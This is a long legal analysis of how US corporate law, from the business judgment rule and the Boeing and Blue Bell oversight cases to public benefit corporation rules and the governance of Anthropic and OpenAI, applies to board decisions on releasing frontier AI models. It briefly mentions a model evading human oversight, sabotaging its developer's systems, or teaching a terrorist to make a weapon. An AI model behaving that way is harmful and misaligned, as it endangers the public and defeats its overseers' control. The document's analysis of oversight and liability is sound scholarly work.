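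Letsou reports the obvious reply that judges regularly decide technical questions, such as whether engineers designed a jet engine properly or a doctor chose the right treatment. But a judge in a jet engine case can hear from experts who agree on most of the physics and have decades of accident reports. Frontier AI has no comparable record, many of the best-informed experts work for the developers, and they disagree about the size of the danger. Judges' lack of expertise is therefore a stronger reason for deference in AI cases than in ordinary business cases.

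Hindsight can't bias a judge who reviews a release beforehand, because she doesn't know how it will turn out. She also doesn't need to reconstruct the decision if the developer has written down its evidence and reasons. Winter was describing suits for damages years after the event, and there would be no such suit after an irreparable loss.

A judge can look at a decision fairly but may not understand it. That is a good reason to have someone better qualified from outside the company examine the evidence, not to leave the matter to the company. Outside review is especially important because the developers, though they know more than a judge about a new model, may not know enough to be trusted on whether it is safe.

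### Leaving catastrophe to regulators

One response is to keep the business judgment rule and have governments deal with catastrophic risk. Roberto Tallarita argued for government control in a 2023 article, after OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman and took him back within a week. Board Agenda reports his conclusion that corporate governance can help during a transition but can't replace public control in the long term. If AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for even a safety-minded board to shut it down.

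Tallarita was writing about boards rather than how courts review them, but his argument fits well with Chandler's. Unlike a court hearing one stockholder's complaint, a regulator can employ specialists, inspect a model before release and apply the same rules to every developer.

Deference also protects cautious boards. Elhauge, in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, argues that a court which doesn't second-guess business decisions necessarily lets managers sacrifice some profit for the public's sake. A board that shelves a lucrative model because it might hurt people gets the same presumption as a board that rushes one out. If judges began to examine such decisions closely, stockholders who wanted an earlier launch could also use that scrutiny to challenge a delay.

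This position works once a regulator has the staff and legal power to stop a model, but a dangerous model might come before then. In the meantime, if courts keep deferring, a steward's decision gets no outside review unless some other arrangement provides it.

### Deference only for human judgment

Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, do not want to weaken the rule either, but they think directors can lose its protection. They write about companies that use AI to make decisions on matters such as hiring and credit. Courts defer to directors because they assume the directors themselves made the decision. If a board passes on the output of a system that it can't question, the rule protects "not discretion, but abdication". The European Union's AI Act doesn't regulate boards directly, but its requirements for human oversight and record-keeping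 make such abdication harder to overlook. Montagnani and Passador worry, though, that companies will respond by producing paperwork rather than thinking about their decisions.

Their argument applies to a developer's release decision only by analogy, but the analogy is close where the developer uses AI to test its new models or summarize the results. A director who approved a model because another model had rated it safe, without knowing how that model reached its rating, would hardly have made a judgment. She should at least be able to explain what the test measured, how it could be wrong and which human checked it.

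This seems a sensible minimum, and it requires little change in the law, since the rule already excludes directors who make no judgment. But it would not stop a founder who understood every test, argued with her staff for a month and then knowingly took a 5% chance of killing everyone. Real engagement improves decisions, but requiring it does not limit how much risk one person may impose on others.

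### Closer scrutiny of irreversible risks

Courts could instead examine the substance of a decision when it might cause irreparable public harm. No Delaware court has done this for AI. In *The Business Judgment Rule as Abstention Doctrine*, Bainbridge describes two views of the rule. Under the first, courts decline to review directors' decisions, while under the second, they apply a lenient standard that includes some objective review of the merits. Closer scrutiny would be a natural extension of the second view but is incompatible with the first.

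Delaware already has a test of roughly this kind for takeovers. Under *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), directors who try to fend off a buyer must show that they had reasonable grounds for seeing a threat and that their response was proportionate. A similar test for AI might apply once a credible assessment found a real chance of irreparable harm. The steward, not the challenger, would then have to show that:

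- she had reasonable grounds for her estimate of the risk, including evidence from someone with no stake in the launch;
- no safer option, such as a later or more limited release, offered most of the same benefit;
- the benefits to the people at risk, and not just to the company, were large enough to justify what remained.

The remedy would have to be an order to wait, since damages would come too late.

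The main drawback of court review is that developers may delay models to protect themselves legally. Letsou compares directors with doctors who order needless tests and avoid promising but risky treatments because they fear being sued. He imagines a patient with a 50% chance of dying within a year, who might accept a 10% risk of dying on the operating table for a chance of ten more years. A surgeon worried about her own liability might talk him out of it. Similarly, a developer worried about a court order might hold back a model that would save lives, or spend months on tests that find nothing, just to satisfy a judge.

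In the earlier example about waiting, a safe release gained 10, an unsafe one lost 1,000 and a delay lost 1. If court review blocked half of the unsafe models and delayed a fifth of the safe ones, it would be worth having whenever the chance that a model was unsafe exceeded about 0.04%. If fear of review led companies to delay every model, and they learned nothing from the delay, the chance would have to exceed 0.2%. Defensive delay therefore raises the threshold fivefold, which is a strong argument for confining review to the few most dangerous decisions.

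That requires a trigger for scrutiny. A measured capability or an outsider's assessment would be harder to manipulate than a company's own documents. If scrutiny began whenever those documents mentioned a serious risk, the company's lawyers would tell its researchers to stop writing such things down. A rival might also sponsor a lawsuit to slow a competitor, and a developer might respond to strict courts by incorporating elsewhere.

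On balance, there is a good case in principle for closer scrutiny, because two of the three reasons for deference don't apply to the public and the third mainly supports using expert reviewers. But a judge could not easily base such scrutiny on the existing duty of care, because someone with the right to sue has to bring the case, and present law hardly ever gives members of the public that right.

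### Who could sue

Directors owe their duty of care to the company and its stockholders, so a claim that they carelessly lost the company's money belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to pursue it. A stockholder can sue on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, but must first ask the board to sue or show with specific facts that asking would be futile. The Citigroup stockholders did not ask, and they lost because they couldn't show that a majority of the board faced a substantial likelihood of personal liability.

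Any money recovered goes to the company. If a suit won $1 billion, a stockholder with one-millionth of the shares would be $1,000 better off. Rothrock observes that the person with an incentive to sue is therefore often the stockholder's lawyer, who can earn a large fee.

A derivative suit also covers only the company's own loss, which may be far smaller than the total harm. If an AI accident did $50 billion of damage and the developer paid $5 billion of it, the company's claim against its directors would start from the $5 billion. The people who bore the other $45 billion would have no share in the claim.

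Those people could sue for negligence instead. Letsou repeats an example from another law professor, Franklin Gevurtz, about an oil company that builds a tanker with a single hull when a double hull might have prevented a disastrous spill. If the owners of the ruined coast sued, a court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable care, but if stockholders sued over the same decision, the business judgment rule would protect the directors. So the law already applies a stricter test when outsiders sue than when investors do, but outsiders can sue only as people who have been hurt, and usually only afterwards. Before a release, a worried citizen has no fiduciary claim, even if the developer is a public benefit corporation, whose directors have extra statutory protection.

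### New laws in Delaware and Texas

Both states changed their company law in 2025 in ways that favor directors. Delaware's Senate Bill 21 mainly concerns loyalty. It created safe harbors for deals in which directors or a controlling stockholder have a personal interest, and left the ordinary duty of care unchanged. But it also narrowed the set of company records that stockholders may inspect. Stockholders use those records to find the specific facts a derivative suit needs, so a careless release would now be somewhat harder to challenge.

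Texas went further with Senate Bill 29, which wrote the business judgment rule into statute for companies listed on a stock exchange and for others that opt in. Someone suing a director or officer must overcome the rule's presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of the law. Gross negligence, the basis of the ruling in *Van Gorkom*, is no longer enough. The law also lets these companies require stockholders to own a minimum proportion of the shares, up to 3%, to bring a derivative suit. At a developer worth $1 trillion, a stockholder might need $30 billion of stock to bring such a suit in a Texas court over how the board approved a model.

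## The Boeing case and board oversight of safety

After two Boeing planes crashed and killed 346 people, the company's stockholders sued. In 2021 a Delaware judge let their case go ahead because Boeing's board allegedly had no system for finding out whether the company's planes were safe. Citigroup's stockholders had lost the same type of claim because the bank had a risk committee that met regularly and because its disastrous investments were legal.

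The board's duty of oversight is the closest thing company law has to a rule about safety. It has become more relevant to AI since governments began passing laws on catastrophic risk, because successful oversight claims have always involved a company that broke the law.

### Why neglecting safety can be disloyal

The duty is usually named after Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million after employees illegally paid doctors to send it patients. In a 1996 opinion on the resulting stockholder lawsuit, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure information about serious problems reaches them. He called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

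Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can breach the duty by making no attempt to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously ignoring it. Either way, they must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they were not doing their job. The bank in *Stone* had paid $50 million in fines because its employees violated an anti-money-laundering law. Its directors still won because they had approved procedures and received regular reports.

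The court also classed the oversight duty as part of the duty of loyalty. Morris James' *Supreme Court Interprets the Duty to Act in Good Faith* points out that this means a director can be disloyal without gaining anything for herself. Exculpation clauses do not cover disloyalty. Even at an AI developer with such a clause, a director who knew the board was getting no information about safety, and chose to leave it that way, could have to pay damages after a disaster.

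### Contaminated ice cream

For years after *Stone*, plaintiffs usually lost because the company could point to some committee or regular report. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a case against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker that apparently had neither. In 2015, listeria bacteria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers.

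According to the complaint, Blue Bell's managers received five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. None of them appeared in the board's minutes, though the minutes recorded that an outside sanitation audit "went well". After the first recall, the directors left the response to management.

The trial judge dismissed the case. Blue Bell had safety manuals, government inspectors visited its plants, and managers regularly told the board about operations, so he thought the stockholders were only complaining that the system had worked badly. The Supreme Court reversed. Manuals and inspections showed what managers were doing, but the board had no committee, schedule or required reports on food safety, which for an ice cream maker was "essential and mission critical". Directors must try to monitor such a risk, though they have wide discretion over how they do it.

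### What Boeing's board did not ask

The stockholders who sued Boeing included pension funds for New York's public employees and Colorado's firefighters and police. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery set out their allegations in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). As in *Citigroup*, the court had to assume that the alleged facts were true.

In 2011 Boeing was losing customers to a fuel-efficient Airbus. Designing a new plane could have taken ten years, so the board chose to put larger engines on the existing 737 and call it the 737 MAX. Three people at the meeting recalled that no director asked how the larger engines would affect safety.

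The engines tended to push the plane's nose up, so Boeing's engineers wrote software, called MCAS, that pushed it back down when a sensor showed the nose too high. The software relied on a single sensor, of a type that had appeared in more than 216 incident reports since 2004. If that sensor failed, the software could force a level plane into a dive. Boeing found in its own analysis that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to react, and then assumed that pilots would react within four. To avoid the expense of simulator training, Boeing kept information about the software from regulators, and the pilots' manuals did not explain it.

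None of the five committees on Boeing's board was responsible for the safety of the company's planes. The audit committee dealt with risk, but it concentrated on finance and production and never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX. Safety was not a regular item at board meetings. Engineers could take their concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, but it had no way of passing them on to the directors. The directors never heard about a warning from a senior manager at the factory, who said in the summer of 2018 that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane." He compared the plant with military operations that had shut down for less, and his superior replied that the military did not have to make a profit.

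### Between the two crashes

On October 29, 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, estimated that without a fix the plane's software would cause a fatal crash every two to three years. At that rate, the chance of another fatal crash in the next four and a half months was between 11% and 17%. Boeing's analysis also found the risk unacceptably high, but its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, kept telling the directors that the plane was safe.

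Muilenburg first wrote to the directors about the crash a week after it happened. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told pilots about the software, he called the article false and blamed the crew. The directors first discussed the crash together on November 23, in a phone call that Muilenburg described as optional. There are no minutes of the call. At their regular meeting in December, they had five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February they formally decided to delay any investigation of their own at least until the regulators had finished.

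On March 10, 2019, the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, over Boeing's objection. In April the board created a committee on airplane safety and spent more than two hours discussing the 737 MAX.

Zurn found that the stockholders could pursue both types of oversight claim. Before the first crash, the board had made no real attempt to monitor safety. Afterwards, even if the directors had a reporting system, as they claimed, they had ignored an obvious warning. Zurn rejected the defense that the board had tracked the FAA's approval process, because the directors had done so to check whether the plane would be ready on time.

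Zurn's evidence of bad faith was less convincing. She relied partly on emails in which Arthur Collins, a director, recalled that the board of a medical device company had opened every meeting with product safety, and proposed that Boeing's directors devote a meeting to the subject. Zurn inferred from this that the directors had known what proper oversight involved. But Collins wrote the emails after the second crash, so he may have been learning from the disaster. If courts are too quick to infer earlier knowledge from such messages, directors will hesitate to suggest improvements in writing. Newspaper interviews with the lead director, David Calhoun, were better evidence. He falsely claimed that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and considered grounding the plane, so he evidently knew what it should have done.

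The case settled before trial for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra. That is about 1% of the $22.5 billion that Boeing estimated the disaster had cost it by 2020. As in any derivative suit, the money was for the company, and the victims' families had to seek compensation separately.

### Why SolarWinds came out differently

SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which exposed up to 18,000 customers, including the Pentagon. For more than two years before that, the full board had not discussed cybersecurity, and one committee had received a single briefing on it. The company had used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019.

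Stockholders sued, and the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). Vice Chancellor Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for a company like SolarWinds. But SolarWinds had not broken any positive law, meaning binding rules made by a legislature or regulator. The stockholders cited guidance from the federal securities regulator and the New York Stock Exchange, but neither set binding rules for managing cyber risk. How much to spend on keeping criminals out was therefore the kind of business judgment that courts leave to directors.

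Glasscock did not rule out oversight claims about business risk. He could imagine an "extreme hypothetical" in which directors would be liable, though no Delaware court had yet found such a case. He also doubted that the connection between a board and a loss caused by outside criminals was close enough for liability. In any case, he could not infer bad faith, because two committees were nominally responsible for cybersecurity and one had heard a briefing. The full boards of SolarWinds and Boeing had paid about equally little attention to their central risks, but SolarWinds' directors were helped by a little committee work and the lack of a binding rule.

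*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that an AI system might be dangerous enough to count as Glasscock's extreme hypothetical. Human extinction would be extreme, but a stockholder who relied on this argument would be asking a judge to accept it for the first time. Glasscock's point about criminals would also help a developer whose model had taught a terrorist to make a weapon. The stockholder would have a better argument if the model itself had sabotaged its developer's systems, because the harm would then come from the company's own product, as it did at Blue Bell.

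### What the new AI laws require

A statute makes an oversight claim easier. The judge only has to decide whether the company obeyed the law, not how much risk it should have taken, and directors can't easily claim that they didn't know the risk needed attention.

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that deal with catastrophic risk from AI. California's is the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53.

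| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Developers covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Test models, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
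| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law deals most directly with what directors should be told. A large developer must let employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. At Boeing, no such report reached the board. The developer must also explain in its framework how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, so the law covers some dangers that arise before release.

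The European rules go further in requiring developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe how they manage them. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, suggests giving oversight of those risks to a board committee or an independent body. That would fill the first gap Zurn found at Boeing.

SB 53 makes a company's published framework legally binding, but this also gives the company a reason to write a vague one. A promise to do "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test before every release.

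### Failures that could now support a claim

No court has applied the oversight duty to an AI developer's handling of catastrophic risk, so any list of possible claims is analysis and not settled law. By analogy with Blue Bell and Boeing, stockholders of a Delaware company covered by SB 53 would have a plausible claim if:

- the board had no committee, regular agenda item or required reports on catastrophic risk;
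- directors never received the quarterly employee reports and, knowing that the law required them, did nothing about it;
- directors learned that the company had skipped a test its framework required, and let the release go ahead;
- directors knew that managers were hiding a reportable incident from the state;
- after a serious incident, the board accepted the chief executive's assurances and put off any inquiry.

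The last of these would be the weakest if no law had been broken, because it would then look more like SolarWinds than Boeing. A board would probably not be liable if it set up a reasonable system but missed something, or if it misread an ambiguous test result.

Voluntary standards are less useful to a plaintiff. Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, argues that the federal government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk has become mandatory in effect, because courts, regulators and customers use it as a benchmark. That may well be true in negligence cases, but in an oversight case, a judge who followed Glasscock would treat the framework much like the stock exchange's guide. Meson also notes that a 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the oversight duty to officers within their own areas of responsibility. This point is more helpful for AI developers, where officers usually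 make the release decision. But Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the stockholders had not shown that the board couldn't be trusted to sue the officers itself.

A plaintiff would also need to show that the company had suffered a substantial loss. A $1 million fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so few people would sue over one. The statutes would matter more after a disaster that cost the company billions, when stockholders could use a breach to show that directors had ignored their duty, but a lawsuit would then come too late if the harm were irreversible. An AI developer may get no warning comparable to Boeing's first crash, so its board has more reason to build a reporting system before anything goes wrong.

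### Strine's proposals

In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Leo Strine (2025), the chief justice who wrote *Marchand*, compares AI with asbestos, leaded gasoline and opioids, which companies sold at a profit without ever paying for all the damage. He wants companies that use AI to be strictly liable at first, so that a victim would not have to prove carelessness. A company could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own system. Once reliable methods existed, a company might escape liability by proving that its system was safe. He would also stop companies from using thinly funded subsidiaries to avoid liability. Liability would pass up the chain of ownership until it reached a company that could pay or, failing that, the individual investors.

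Stricter liability would add little protection against a catastrophe that no company could pay for, so his proposals for boards are more relevant to that case. He argues that audit committees already have too much to do and that their members are experts in finance, so a board should have a separate committee for the main dangers of its industry, with directors who understand them. He also says that directors should see the company's AI at work, replace colleagues who can't keep up, and encourage employees to raise concerns, and that pay should not depend on sales alone.

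Strine also wants directors to insist on explanations they can follow, and cites Enron as a warning. Enron protected itself against a fall in its share price with contracts from entities that held little except Enron shares. If the price fell, the protection would disappear too, and one plain question from the board would have revealed this. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by relying on one of its models to check another. If both had the same flaw, the checker might fail when the company needed it, and a director could ask about that risk without being an engineer.

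Strine is less persuasive when he writes that developing AI rapidly and carelessly would solve no urgent problem. If AI could halve the death rate, as in one of Jones's scenarios, delay would also lead to deaths. But Strine does not oppose development, and boards could carry out all of his proposals for them quickly.

### Careful monitoring of a terrible risk

Suppose Boeing's directors had done everything Zurn found missing. After the first crash, a safety committee would have heard the FAA's estimate, debated it for a day and voted to keep the planes flying while engineers fixed the software. As long as the company broke no law, stockholders would have a much weaker oversight claim against this board than against the real one. The second crash would have been just as likely, and the directors would have known the odds. But a court would probably treat their vote as a business judgment,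 because the oversight duty is aimed at directors who knowingly fail to monitor a risk, and this board would have monitored the risk and accepted it.

Monitoring still prevents some disasters, because many directors would refuse to take such a risk if they knew about it. Muilenburg later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the planes soon after the first crash. Monitoring is less useful when the people in charge already know the danger and want to go ahead. Frontier developers describe possible catastrophes in their own published policies, so their directors almost certainly know about them.

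The new statutes do not close this gap because none of them sets a maximum level of risk. California requires a developer to publish the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, but lets the developer choose them. A company could publish a framework that allowed a high chance of disaster, follow it exactly, report every incident on time and brief its board each month. If it then released a model that looked dangerous in its own tests, its stockholders would have little basis for an oversight claim.

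## Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park and the duties of public benefit corporation directors

Stockholders have little chance of winning an oversight claim against a board that studied a danger and accepted it. The directors of Anthropic and OpenAI have a further duty, because both companies are public benefit corporations, whose boards must weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders' financial interests. Delaware has allowed companies to take this form since 2013, but no Delaware judge ruled on what the directors owe until July 2026, in a case about a student lender.

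The ruling gives directors of public benefit corporations wide discretion. A board can give up profit to make AI safer, and stockholders will find it hard to win a lawsuit over that choice. But a board that puts profit first gets almost the same protection.

### MPower's cash crisis

MPower Financing lends to international students who want to attend college in the United States. Its loan agreements required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, and it was going to fall short. Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, had already lent it nearly $109 million and owned about a quarter of its stock. The day before the deadline, they offered $20 million of new money on condition that they could exchange their old debt for shares. The deal would raise their stake to nearly 85% and cut everyone else's from 74.5% to 15%. The final exchange price was $2.25 a share,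 about a seventh of the price in MPower's last funding round in 2021.

MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal, who hired their own lawyers and bankers. According to the stockholders' complaint, other investors had nine days to bid, and the bankers turned away a group of existing stockholders who offered to raise $20 million. The company's lawyer and chief executive had recommended a stockholder vote, and holders of more than half the stock requested one in writing. The committee approved the deal in March without a stockholder vote.

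The stockholders sued, relying on *Revlon*, which requires directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation to try to get the best price for its stockholders. Vice Chancellor Cook (2026), in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, concluded that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because they can't balance several interests while putting price above the rest. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that he did not rely on this conclusion to dismiss the case and that it does not bind later courts.

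This freedom could matter a great deal if someone tried to buy an AI developer and cut back its safety work. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave a comparable example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Twitter's directors might have thought that Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered what he would do with the company.

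### Section 365

The main rules are in section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Under 365(a), the board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, what is best for people "materially affected" by what the company does, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute doesn't set weights for these. Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that directors could give profit a third of the weight or only a fifth. Presumably they could also give it nearly all.

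Section 365(b) contains a safe harbor under which directors satisfy their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and do not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under the same subsection, directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the company affects them or has promised to benefit them.

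This protection is stronger than an exculpation clause, which covers only damages, because directors who meet the conditions of 365(b) have committed no breach. The funds in *Drakes Landing* benefited too, since nobody can be liable for helping with a breach that did not happen. For the same reason, the safe harbor should defeat a request to block the release of an AI model.

Under Section 365(c), a director's stock does not by itself give her a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would at an ordinary company. If she has no conflict, failing to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under an exculpation clause, unless the certificate of incorporation makes it so. An AI company's founder could therefore own billions of dollars of its stock and still count as disinterested when voting on a release that would raise the stock price.

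The safe harbor covers only directors. At Anthropic, officers normally make the final decision on a model, and *Drakes Landing* did not concern officers.

### Why the MPower stockholders lost

The stockholders admitted that they had no facts showing gross negligence and that the committee's members had no conflict of interest. They mainly objected that the bankers had searched badly for a better deal. Cook replied that this concerned only the stockholders' money, one of the three interests the committee had to consider, and that the complaint contained nothing about the other two. The stockholders later argued in a brief that the committee had not balanced the interests at all, but it was too late to add this to their complaint, and they offered no evidence. They could have demanded the company's records but had not tried.

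The last part of the safe harbor excludes decisions that nobody of sound judgment would approve. Cook treated such a decision as equivalent to waste, in which a company gives something away for practically nothing. MPower had received cash it urgently needed, so its decision was not waste.

Cook left open whether courts should sometimes apply a stricter test. When an ordinary corporation sells control, judges use enhanced scrutiny, asking whether the directors acted reasonably, not just whether they were grossly negligent. He suggested that judges might apply "PBC" enhanced scrutiny to public benefit corporations, checking whether directors had balanced the three interests within a reasonable range. He did not develop the idea because he thought these stockholders would have lost under either test. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*,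 read 365(b) as a business judgment rule written into statute, which would leave little room for the stricter test. In any case, releasing a model is not a sale of control, so a stockholder challenging a release would probably have to show gross negligence.

Part of the reasoning would cause trouble in an AI case. Morrison Foerster observes that, under Cook's approach, a director might have a defense if she considered just one of the three interests. If so, a stockholder who proved that the board had ignored every safety test might still lose, because the board would surely have considered stockholders' financial interests. That would be absurd, and the firm advises boards to consider all three interests anyway.

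The waste test is also a poor way to judge a dangerous product, because it depends only on what the company received and not on what other people might lose. A release that earned $10 billion would not be waste even if it had a 20% chance of killing everyone. The statute is broad enough for a later judge to decide that no sensible person would approve such a release, but the only ruling so far suggests the opposite.

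### Anthropic's trustees and founders

Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026 and planned to list its shares in November. Its stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Fried and Reiter report that the company's certificate of incorporation does not specify how directors should balance that aim against the other two interests.

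Under the structure in the prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven founders share a special class of stock that has no financial value but carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In February 2026 each founder appeared to own slightly under 2% of the company, or about 13% between them. Outside investors, including anyone who buys the listed shares, cannot elect any director without the founders' support.

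This protects the company well against impatient investors, but it also makes the company's caution depend on the founders and a few trustees. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and there were three of them in January 2026. In April 2026, four of the seven directors held Trust seats. One of those four was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a founder, so the Trust's majority depended on a senior executive.

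It is hard to see who would correct the trustees if they became careless. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) notes that, according to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and certain large, long-term stockholders can sue to enforce the Trust's terms. Stockholders might sue over lost money, but they would have little reason to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe and profitable.

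Investors also had what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", which let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not disclosed how large that majority had to be. If the founders' new votes count toward it, other investors can't use the switch without the founders, so the trustees have less to fear from those investors and more from the founders.

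Listing makes it much easier to sue over the balancing duty. At an unlisted public benefit corporation, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can bring such a suit, which at Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion meant $7.6 billion of stock. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, so a small pension fund could bring a case, although it would still have to get past 365(b).

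### OpenAI's ban on weighing profit against safety

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider the stockholders' financial interests or anything else (quoted in Fried and Reiter). This rule was one of the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, and the company wrote it into its certificate of incorporation. The directors' duty to balance interests applies only to other matters.

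On paper, OpenAI's rule is much stronger than Anthropic's. A director who voted to release a risky model because the company needed the revenue would be violating OpenAI's certificate. She might also lose the safe harbor, since section 365(b) protects only decisions that involve balancing and the certificate forbids balancing here. No court has considered the question, and OpenAI could argue that its certificate had done the balancing in advance.

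The rule is less strict than it looks, because the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". A director who believed that an early release would save lives could vote for it without considering money. OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Jesse Fried said in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that the change was unlikely to matter much, because the attorneys general still require a focus on safety. But the attorneys general's terms direct the board to consider only the mission, so the mission's wording matters more than he suggests.

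Which decisions are safety issues is also arguable. The attorneys general count everything the Safety and Security Committee decides as a safety issue, so profit is irrelevant once the committee takes up a model. If the committee doesn't take up a model, directors could try to treat its release as an ordinary commercial matter.

OpenAI's investors have little power to resist any of this. The OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of the company but appoints all its directors, and the Foundation's own board chooses its successors. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in a year, but the Foundation can then replace them with whomever it likes.

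The more important difference from Anthropic is that public officials can enforce OpenAI's terms. Fried and Reiter think the attorneys general could intervene, without owning stock, if the Foundation kept directors who acted against the mission or if the safety committee failed to do its job. But they would need to find out what had happened, and they might also agree to weaker terms. Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made a stock market listing difficult, he would not be surprised to see the company ask them to modify the agreement.

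### Permission without enforcement

Suppose two public benefit corporations have each built a model with an estimated 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. Both boards spend a week studying the tests, and no director has a conflict of interest. The first board delays release for a year to reduce the risk, giving up $10 billion. The second releases its model immediately. If both companies have ordinary certificates like Anthropic's, section 365(b) very probably protects both boards.

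The statute treats the two boards alike, but only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they are not neutral. The cautious board has certainly cost them money, while the other has probably made them some. Members of the public have no claim, although they have the most reason to object to the second board's decision.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports a more basic doubt among scholars about whether the public benefit form adds much, since the business judgment rule already protects ordinary directors who consider the public. Fried and Reiter reply persuasively that directors of an ordinary company can get away with sacrificing some profit if they do it modestly, quietly or occasionally, while directors of a public benefit corporation can do it openly for years. Cutting-edge safety work may well require such open, prolonged sacrifice if it means spending billions or repeatedly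 losing a lead to competitors.

The statute requires the board to send stockholders a statement at least every two years with its objectives for the public benefit, its measures of progress and an assessment of how well the company has done. But the directors choose the objectives and measures, and they don't have to publish the statement unless the company's rules require it. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) warns that being a public benefit corporation "is not a free pass" and advises directors to keep a clear record that they considered each interest. This is sound advice for avoiding legal trouble, but a board could follow it and still choose profit every time.

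### Amoral drift

If courts won't make a board keep to its mission, whether it does so depends largely on who else has power over it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies gradually give up social commitments under market pressure. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* applies the idea to Anthropic and OpenAI and argues that both defended themselves against the wrong people by limiting the power of ordinary investors while giving valuable stakes to employees and technology suppliers, who can do far more damage by leaving.

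OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the main evidence. When the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and much of its money, promised them jobs. The employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors backed away from buying their shares after the firing, and a sale that closed three months later valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but within days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

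The chapter acknowledges that its explanation is partly speculative, and employees may have had other reasons to want Altman back. But it is still right on its central point that a board can't make much use of its legal freedom if the people who build the models will leave when it does.

One remedy in the chapter is to pay employees more shares when the company meets safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, and the board that measures it might have drifted too. Such shares also usually take three years to pay out, while some dangers could take much longer to appear. The chapter concludes that citizens who take the threat seriously should not rely on companies' private arrangements to address it.

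### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter argue that "mission guardians", their term for people such as OpenAI's nonprofit directors and Anthropic's trustees, may act rashly and hurt both investors and the guardians' own cause. These guardians can override investors and answer to nobody else. Most critics expect them to give in to financial pressure instead.

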